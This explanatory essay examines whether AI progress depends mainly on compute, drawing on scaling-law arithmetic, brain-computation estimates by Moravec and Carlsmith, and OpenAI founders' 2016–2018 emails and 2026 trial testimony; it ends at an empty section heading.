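# Does AI progress depend on ever larger computers? The compute-bottleneck thesis and the comparison with the brain

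## What the compute-bottleneck thesis claims

The compute-bottleneck thesis holds that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is limited mainly by access to very large computers. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a computer performs, or the hardware available to perform it. According to the thesis, the methods for building far more capable systems either exist already or will be found once researchers have the hardware to try them, so the organisation with the largest machines should lead. Defenders often compare such machines with the human brain. If intelligence comes from the brain's some 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, they argue, a machine with human abilities should need to be about as large, and that size might also be enough. The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made similar arguments in emails about their laboratory's budget. The *International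 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments.

### Four separate claims

The thesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them can be weak evidence for the others.

- The necessity claim: without enough compute, no algorithm will produce human-level AI.
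- The main-driver claim: most of the gain in AI capability has come from more compute.
- The sufficiency claim: given enough compute, the right algorithms will follow, or existing ones will do.
- The research-bottleneck claim: compute limits the pace of AI research more than the number or talent of researchers does.

The necessity claim can be true while the sufficiency claim is false. Suppose human-level AI needs a machine of a certain size, and several laboratories already own one. If nobody could find the right learning method even with such machines, buying a second one would not help. The research-bottleneck claim can also be true while the main-driver claim is false. Better algorithms might account for most past gains, but if finding them took thousands of trial runs on scarce hardware, compute still limited how fast research could go.

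Writers differ in how much they claim. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, Gwern states the strong form of the sufficiency claim, that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale computers had not yet reached. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives software a larger role. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil thinks the software will take longer than the hardware because developers can only create it once fast machines exist. He expected brain-like computing power by 2020 and strong AI by 2030, so even on his schedule something other than hardware limits progress for a decade.

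### Units and uses of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs a total of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. A program trains a network by running it on examples and making small changes to the parameters to reduce its error. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns by predicting the next token.

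Laboratories use compute for three purposes. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, and the research-bottleneck claim is mostly about this kind. Inference compute runs the model after training. The balance between these uses has been shifting. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model spend more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. Larger initial training runs still help.

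For a language model, a short rule gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, or 4N FLOP. The two passes together take 6N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens requires 6ND.

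Chinchilla, a language model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need almost 19 years for this. Using the trained model takes far less computation, because it needs only the forward pass, which is about 2N, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, per token.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model built to test how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. (The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher because it is an approximation that leaves out some operations.) Chinchilla used practically the same amount of compute and beat Gopher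 over a wide range of tests, so extra training compute does not explain its advantage. This counts against any version of the main-driver claim that attributes all progress to compute. It does not count against the research-bottleneck claim, because Hoffmann and colleagues found the better division by training more than 400 other models, which also required hardware.

### Synapses and parameters

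A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by firing brief electrical pulses, and a synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals to another. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. Other estimates of the number of synapses go as high as 10¹⁵.

The neuron count comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. According to BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she noticed that her colleagues were all repeating a number that nobody had established, so she dissolved whole brains and counted the neurons' nuclei. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against objections to the sample size and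 method. This dispute matters much less for comparisons with machines than the tenfold uncertainty about synapses.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so 10¹⁴ synapses is about 1,400 times as many, and 10¹⁵ is about 14,000 times as many. These ratios are meaningful only if a synapse and a parameter do similar jobs. The idea that they do goes back to connectionism, a school of cognitive science that modelled the mind as a network of simple units. In Rumelhart's *The Architecture of Mind*, every connection between units has a strength, which is a single number. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. All long-term knowledge is stored in the strengths.

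Anyone who compares a language model's parameter count with the brain's synapse count assumes that one number captures what a synapse contributes and that the rest of the neuron does little computation of its own. The counts also don't show how often each parameter or synapse is used. A language model uses each parameter once per token, and a synapse is used whenever its neuron fires, so two systems of equal size can differ widely in FLOP/s.

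### From possibility to evolution

The most modest use of the brain is as proof that the task is possible. Brains are physical objects with the abilities in question, so some arrangement of matter of that size and speed can produce them. Carlsmith (2020) uses the brain this way in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which estimates how much computing power would suffice. In his summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. Such an estimate cannot establish the necessity claim, because a different design might need less computing power. It also cannot establish the sufficiency claim, because a machine fast enough to run the right program is useless without that program.

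The size argument goes further and treats the brain's number of synapses as a target for a machine's number of parameters. Machines well below the target should fall short of human ability, and machines near the target may match it. Both claims assume that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter. The first also assumes that no other design can do the same work with fewer parts, which we cannot learn from the brain alone.

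A third argument starts from evolution. Natural selection, a process that involves no understanding of intelligence, produced human minds by keeping the variants that left more offspring. On one account, it did so largely by enlarging a brain plan that other primates share. If undirected search and more neurons were enough, engineers with big computers and fairly crude methods should succeed too. But the search ran over enormous numbers of animals for hundreds of millions of years, which could amount to more compute than anyone will ever own. And the enlargement, if that is what happened, started from a plan that selection had already refined, an advantage that an arbitrary network lacks.

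### Sutskever's argument from speed

The fourth argument rests on an old premise, that neurons are slow. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, pointed out how few sequential steps intelligent activity takes. Rumelhart calculates that because neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, a mental act lasting a second has room for about a hundred sequential steps. Both used this to cast doubt on theories of the mind that require long chains of operations.

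Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the same premise into a prediction about machines. The steps, as Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, gave them in January 2015, are these:

1. A human neuron fires no more than about 100 times per second.
2. People can recognise a face or an object in about a tenth of a second.
3. In that time a neuron can fire only about ten times, so the brain must finish the task in about ten sequential steps, with very many neurons working side by side at each step.
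4. One layer of an artificial network is also one parallel step: its units all calculate at once and pass their results to the next layer.
5. A large network of ten layers could therefore do the task too, provided its connections had the right values.

Mathematicians had already shown that a neural network can approximate any continuous function, as Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* notes in its account of a talk by Sutskever. But that result puts no useful limit on how large the network needs to be. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) could solve any recognition problem by reserving one neuron for every possible case, but there are so many possible photographs that such a network could not physically be built. Sutskever's argument provides a limit, because the brain can recognize what is in photographs without being impossibly large.

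In an interview, Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever said that this belief lay behind his work with Alex Krizhevsky, whose fast code for graphics chips let them train larger image-recognition networks than anyone had before. Their results were much better than their rivals'. In a 2020 podcast interview, Fridman's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said his main doubt at the time was whether there would be enough compute. Someone who believes that a suitable network exists, and that its size is the only obstacle, will naturally want more hardware. In *Overview*, Guerzhoy (2016) reused slides from Sutskever for a Toronto course. They state without hedging that success is guaranteed with a large enough network, enough labelled examples and a large enough budget for chips.

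The argument does not support so strong a claim. Sutskever called it a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact, because real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones. If a single real neuron does the work of several layers, ten layers are too few. Real neurons may also be less powerful, in which case a smaller network would be enough. The argument also applies only to quick tasks. By the same count, an hour of thought allows 360,000 firings in sequence, so a ten-layer network does not show what proving a theorem requires. In the interview with Beyer, Sutskever expected models capable of more sequential computation to do better. Today's models do some of this computation by writing out intermediate steps.

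The largest gap is between showing that a good network exists and finding it. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error. There is no proof that this should work on deep networks. Sutskever noted that finding the best network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast, and that for some datasets this holds even with only three hidden units. He also reported training networks on parity, which means deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. He succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31. A network of modest size can compute parity for 31 digits, so training failed to find a solution that exists.

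Similarly, most researchers in the early 2000s believed that gradient descent could not train deep networks with ten layers, and their experiments supported this. In a 2015 interview that appears in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever explained that training failed because the random starting values were too small. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers, and the algorithm can no longer detect how the input affects the output. Larger starting values solved the problem. A faster computer would not have solved it, though a defender of the thesis can fairly reply that cheap computing makes such mistakes easier to find.

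Training a network also requires data, which spending on chips does not provide. Sutskever estimated that a network with N parameters of 32 bits each needs at most about 32N training examples to generalise to new cases. For 10¹⁴ parameters that would be 3.2 × 10¹⁵ labelled examples, which no one could collect. By the time of the interview with Fridman, he considered this theory very incomplete, because networks also generalise from fewer examples than they have parameters.

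### Which evidence bears on which claim

Estimates of the brain's computing power, and the amounts of training compute that forecasters derive from them, are relevant to the necessity and sufficiency claims to the extent that the comparison between neurons and artificial units holds. Comparisons between species test the size argument by showing how closely ability follows the number of neurons. The history of AI can show whether a lack of hardware or a lack of ideas delayed breakthroughs, which is relevant to the necessity claim. Cases where old ideas began to work on new machines are also relevant to the main-driver claim.

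Training experiments vary compute while holding the method fixed. They measure the effect of more compute within the range tested, so applying their results to the sufficiency claim requires extrapolation. The most direct evidence on the main-driver claim comes from statistical studies of released models that separate the gains from compute from those due to better algorithms. Evidence on the research-bottleneck claim comes from how laboratories with less hardware have fared and from economic estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Surveys touch on all four claims, but they record only what researchers believe, and a shortage of chips may bias researchers toward seeing compute as the bottleneck.

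## Emails and testimony: how OpenAI's founders argued for larger budgets

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab that depended on Elon Musk and other donors, so its founders had to explain to Musk what they needed money for. Much of their correspondence became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI (2024) published a selection as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Between February 2016 and July 2017, Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, moved from the view that AI mainly lacked ideas to the view that hardware limits what researchers can discover.

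### From missing ideas to large experiments

At first the founders saw money mostly as a way to attract people. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a November 2015 email in which Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. A few weeks later he told the new staff that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration.

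In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever that he was surprised how long the field was taking to work out "concepts", which did not sound hard to him. Sutskever disagreed. He replied that researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning from examples without labels), transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task for another) and learning over a lifetime. He thought AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, and that top people produce such ideas. Large clusters of computers were worth having, in his view, but played "a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He therefore left the necessity claim open and came close to denying the research-bottleneck claim.

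By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his emphasis, and in a progress report to Musk he credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. In the past, he explained, a large cluster could run many experiments side by side but could not speed up a single one, so Google's only advantage was that it could run more of them, and a university group could keep up. Several research groups had since found ways to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) on one experiment. An experiment could now be 100 times larger than one machine allowed and take about as long. He estimated that the smallest cluster with which a laboratory could compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

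Sutskever gave no calculation for the 95%, and economists have since tried to measure how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. His claim is also narrower than the usual research-bottleneck claim. On his account, a laboratory with thousands of machines that it cannot combine has plenty of compute but gains little from it. Musk accepted the conclusion and replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to keep compute from being a constraint.

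### The argument of July 2017

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, an email with the subject "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The email contains the most complete version of the compute-bottleneck thesis in OpenAI's published correspondence.

Sutskever wrote that the previous five years had shown that one of the earliest ideas in AI, neural networks, was right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. He was answering the common assumption that AI must be hard because clever researchers have failed at it for decades.

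He also claimed that breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, and he gave a psychological reason. When a run takes longer, researchers cannot keep everything in their heads while they improve the model through repeated attempts. When it takes less time, they just train a bigger model. Training time therefore stays about the same, and hardware speed determines how large an experiment can be and which breakthroughs are within reach.

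At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training Chinchilla would take almost 19 years. Finishing in ten days would require a machine nearly 700 times as fast. If Sutskever was right, researchers with slower machines would probably not have made discoveries that require models of that size, however talented they were.

He argued that fast computers were necessary by comparing AI research with physics. Physicists with too small a particle accelerator cannot find out how the universe works, and on computers that are too slow "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He denied that AI progress was simply a hardware game, but said that slow computers may have caused all past failures.

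He also admitted that several key ideas were still missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, be curious, discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he wrote that if researchers had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, history indicated that they would find the right algorithms. This is an indirect form of the sufficiency claim, because he expected researchers with enough hardware to find the missing ideas.

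The pattern of 7 to 10 days does not support that conclusion. If researchers' patience determines how long experiments last, most successes and most failures will last about that long on any hardware, so the pattern cannot show that faster machines turn failures into successes. OpenAI also soon departed from the pattern. Fortune (2019) reported that the company took ten months to train its systems for the video game Dota 2. Sutskever could have answered that researchers still tried out their ideas in shorter runs.

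The comparison with accelerators is also imperfect. The designers of the Large Hadron Collider knew from theory roughly which energies they needed to find the Higgs boson, or whatever existed in its place, while Sutskever had no theory of how much compute AGI needs. A larger instrument also does not guarantee the answers its builders hope for. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, but they still do not know what dark matter is.

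Sutskever ended the email with a budget, proposing that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000. He wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but that he had "reason to believe" AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He did not give the reason. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, because OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". That remark contradicts the research-bottleneck claim, at least for OpenAI in the summer of 2017. But his argument was about the longer run, when hardware could still have been the limit.

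### What Dota 2 contributed

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight for control of a map. OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. Its system trained by self-play, against copies of itself, and learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its network to make the rewarded ones more likely.

Self-play made compute look more valuable because a program that plays against itself generates its own training data, so more compute also means more data. An image classifier, by contrast, needs labelled photographs that somebody has to collect. Sutskever told Musk that self-play gets "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, and because opponents that improve together always give each other the right level of challenge. He called it a key path to AGI.

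The founders also learned from the project how quickly costs could rise. In June 2017 each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the networks were extremely small and played only the one-against-one variant. Sutskever expected experiments for the full game to be at least ten times larger. In July he reported that each day of training made the program stronger.

On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players at one-against-one. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report on the trial of Musk's lawsuit, quotes testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman recalled Musk saying straight after the win that they had to find a way to get far more capital. Sutskever testified that the victory started the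 discussion about creating a for-profit company.

OpenAI got some of its computing at a discount. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk proposed terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* (2026) describes trial exhibits about Musk's part in securing such discounts. According to one message in the exhibits, OpenAI's program was improving so quickly at the full game of Dota 2 that some employees worried AGI was closer than they had thought. PC Gamer pointed out that AGI had still not arrived in 2026. Dota 2 has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can run continuously. Success there was good evidence that more compute helps with such games, but much weaker evidence that it helps with work in which nobody can simulate the consequences of an action or score the result automatically.

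### How the predictions turned out

Sutskever gave dates for many of his expectations, so readers can check them. Where he gave a length of time instead, it runs from the date of the email in the table.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A program that masters one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | It beat the best players in August 2017. |
| A complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | August 2017 | Researchers still have no complete solution. |
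| A robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates balls | December 2017 | In December 2018 Altman was still planning to release demonstrations. OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019. |
| "Completely solved" robotics | July 2020 | Robots still cannot do most manual work reliably. |
| An AI proof of a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | AI systems began to settle open mathematical problems around 2025 and 2026. |
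| Consistent AI wins in programming competitions | July 2020 | OpenAI announced in September 2025 that its system had solved all 12 problems of a world final for university teams. |
| Convincing chatbots that do not pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human | July 2020 | Chatbots held fluent short conversations by 2020. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. |
| The algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025 | No laboratory had a system by then that researchers generally accepted as AGI. |

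The last prediction was that within as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a simulation where many programs compete.

Sutskever's most accurate prediction was about the project his team was about to finish. Apart from chatbots, his three-year predictions came true about five years late or have not come true at all. The delay is hard to interpret because he also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2017, the V100, had a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for neural networks, and the H100 of 2022 reached about 10¹⁵, eight times as fast. Laboratories made up part of the difference by buying more chips. A defender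 of the thesis can therefore argue that the abilities came late because hardware improved more slowly than Sutskever expected.

Sutskever was right that more compute would help with several of these tasks, but he was largely wrong about which algorithm it would help. ChatGPT and the programming systems grew out of language models trained on human text, and the simulated competition between agents that he had expected to matter played little part in their initial training.

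### Necessary and possibly sufficient

In January 2018 Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Another email to Musk that month made a stronger claim about compute than Sutskever had. Its author strongly suspected that compute would be necessary and "possibly even sufficient" for AGI. OpenAI removed the author's name when it published the email, but Andrej Karpathy most likely wrote it. He was a founding member of OpenAI who by then directed AI work at Tesla, Musk's car company, and Brockman's reply to Musk of 31 January mentions a chart that "Andrej sent" in the same exchange. If Karpathy wrote the email, the strongest form of the claim came from one of Musk's employees, at a time when Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla.

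Brockman replied with a three-year plan that included custom AI hardware and a massive data centre as well as the software team. He thought deep learning had only a few remaining limitations. Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would be too little and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that most people at his company had been very skeptical of OpenAI's claim that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. In a Financial Times report on the investment, Brockman said that most of the benefits would go to whoever has the biggest computer. His remark is about competition, and it could be true even if no computer were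 big enough for AGI. According to the same report, OpenAI wanted a system that could run an AI model the size of a human brain.

### The brain as an argument for money

The published emails of 2016 to 2018 contain no such target. In July 2017 Sutskever mentioned the brain once, when he explained why hardware would become faster. Neural networks, like the brain, can do many calculations at the same time, and companies were building chips to exploit this. Brockman made a similar point after the Dota win, in the Y Combinator interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*. Ordinary computers move data between a processor and a separate memory. He expected the fastest machines for neural networks to look "kind of like the brain", with many units that keep their own memory close by and communicate with their neighbours. Both men were describing the hardware's design, and neither compared its size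 with the brain's. OpenAI redacted parts of the emails, so the size argument may appear in a passage that is still private.

Sutskever used the size of the brain to explain OpenAI's budget when he testified in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. "You need the big computer because the brain is a big computer", he told the jury, according to the Associated Press, and he put the brain at a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses. According to WIRED's report on the hearing, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said that a machine the size of the human brain would take "a lot of dollars". The search for donations had some success, but the consensus was to turn to a for-profit structure. When the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, Sutskever compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat.

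The comparison assumes that ability increases with brain size across species, which is a question for studies of neuron counts. An ant and a cat also differ in their senses, their bodies and the way their brains are organised. Sutskever was explaining a past decision to a jury, and by late 2025 he was saying publicly that AI needed new research ideas more than further scaling.

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, also gave investors such a count in his 30-year vision, presented in 2010. He estimated that the brain has 30 billion neurons and predicted that a single chip would have more transistors than that by 2018. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, has 54 billion transistors. But a chip with more transistors than the brain has neurons does not come close to matching the brain, because a transistor is only a switch, while a neuron receives signals through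 thousands of synapses.

### Belief and interest

The founders probably believed what they wrote. Sutskever had already argued in January 2015, before OpenAI existed, that a sufficiently large network could do what people do in a tenth of a second. His emails changed after it became possible to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, a development he described in detail. Musk and the founders later became opponents in court, but in 2018 both sides thought that OpenAI needed billions of dollars. Musk's agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the high price also supported his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

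The founders had reasons to exaggerate. Sutskever wrote the July 2017 email to a donor and ended its list of requests by calling funding the biggest factor outside OpenAI's control. In September 2017, he and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) covers Brockman's testimony about a journal entry from the same year, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion when he testified. Wanting to become rich doesn't make the founders wrong about what AI costs, but these admissions make it unsafe to treat their confidence as independent evidence for their argument.

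The lawsuit also complicates this evidence. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself, and it used them to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Its enormous need for compute was central to this defence. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever's statement that there is no big computer without funding supported the same position. He had a financial interest in OpenAI, with a stake that Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) puts at roughly $7 billion, but he had left in 2024 to found a competing laboratory, and some of his testimony about Altman's honesty helped Musk.

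The court did not settle whether OpenAI needed the money as badly as its founders claimed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jury deliberated for less than two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned promises and motives, and the founders could have been sincere but wrong about how much compute AGI needs.

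### From $10 billion to $856 billion

Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs had grown from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). This is a nearly 1,700-fold increase, with spending more than doubling each year on average. Sutskever was right that spending would have to grow exponentially, but the 2026 budget alone is five times his estimate of the total hardware cost of AGI.

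*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute through 2030, and that a July presentation raised it to $856 billion. The presentation also forecast $840 billion of revenue through 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI thus expected to spend slightly more on computing and infrastructure than it would earn in revenue.

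OpenAI showed these plans to potential investors and may never spend the full amount. In November 2026 Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and arrived at $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). His total assumes that no contract is delayed or cancelled.

The $856 billion is about 86 times the 2017 estimate, but Sutskever was estimating only the hardware needed to build AGI. The new projection also includes the cost of running models for customers, which OpenAI did not have in 2017. Defenders of the thesis can take the increase as a sign that AGI needs more compute than anyone expected, and critics can take it as a sign that something other than compute was missing. The original estimate does not help to decide between them because Sutskever gave it in dollars. A dollar buys more computation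 each year, so $10 billion does not correspond to a fixed number of FLOP. Testing whether a machine is large enough requires a target in units of computation, which researchers have tried to derive from the brain.

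## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Neurons do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so researchers cannot measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s directly. They estimate it from programs that do the same job as part of the brain, models of single cells, the brain's energy use, and the signals its neurons exchange. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Much of this billionfold difference comes from disagreement about how much of a neuron's activity a machine would have to reproduce.

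### Moravec's retina

In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow to interpret images from two cameras in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started again with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Researchers knew roughly what the retina does and had written robot vision programs that did something similar.

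Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes 10⁷ detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

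The last step is to multiply by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In the 1980s Moravec measured size by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second, so he must have treated the brain as 10,000 retinas. With the neuron counts in his 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the factor would be 1,000. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so this switch alone raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴.

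Moravec also checked his result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but had no independent evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

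The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where moving objects will go, signals when something expected fails to appear and adapts to different lighting. Moravec also acknowledged that his figure leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

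His hardware forecast was about right. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, though the comparison is approximate because an instruction is not exactly a FLOP. He also expected these machines to be suitable for humanlike robots, but nobody has built such a robot with one.

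### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2020 report is the most thorough attempt at such an estimate, trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

| Method | Basis | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The cost of modelling the signals between the brain's cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, with Moravec's retina figure | A program that detects edges and movement | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
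| Functional, with newer retina models | Deep networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the laws of physics | At most about 10²² |
| Communication | The rate at which neurons pass on signals | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method generalises Moravec's approach. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, puts the ratio of brain to retina between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether the comparison is by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The choice of retina model affects the estimate even more. Deep networks that predict how the retina's output cells fire would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. They predict responses to natural images better than other models, but nobody has shown that the task requires networks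 of this size.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes input from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, and matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and because such networks misclassify some altered pictures that people recognise correctly. But even the higher figure would have to be more than 100,000 times too low for the true value to exceed 10¹⁷. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

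The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Carlsmith cites a calculation by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that uses a lower energy per bit and arrives at 1.6 × 10²².) If imitating each erasure takes no more than one FLOP, the maximum number of erasures per second is also an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain. However, Landauer's principle does not limit operations that erase nothing, and the brain might perform some that take many FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, though several physicists and other experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind.

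For the communication method, Carlsmith draws on AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second in the brain. In the few computers it examined, a machine that performed 10¹² FLOP/s could pass about 1.7 × 10⁹ such signals per second. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, because the constraints on wiring were different for engineered computers and evolved brains. Carlsmith did not check these numbers.

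### From synapses to FLOP/s

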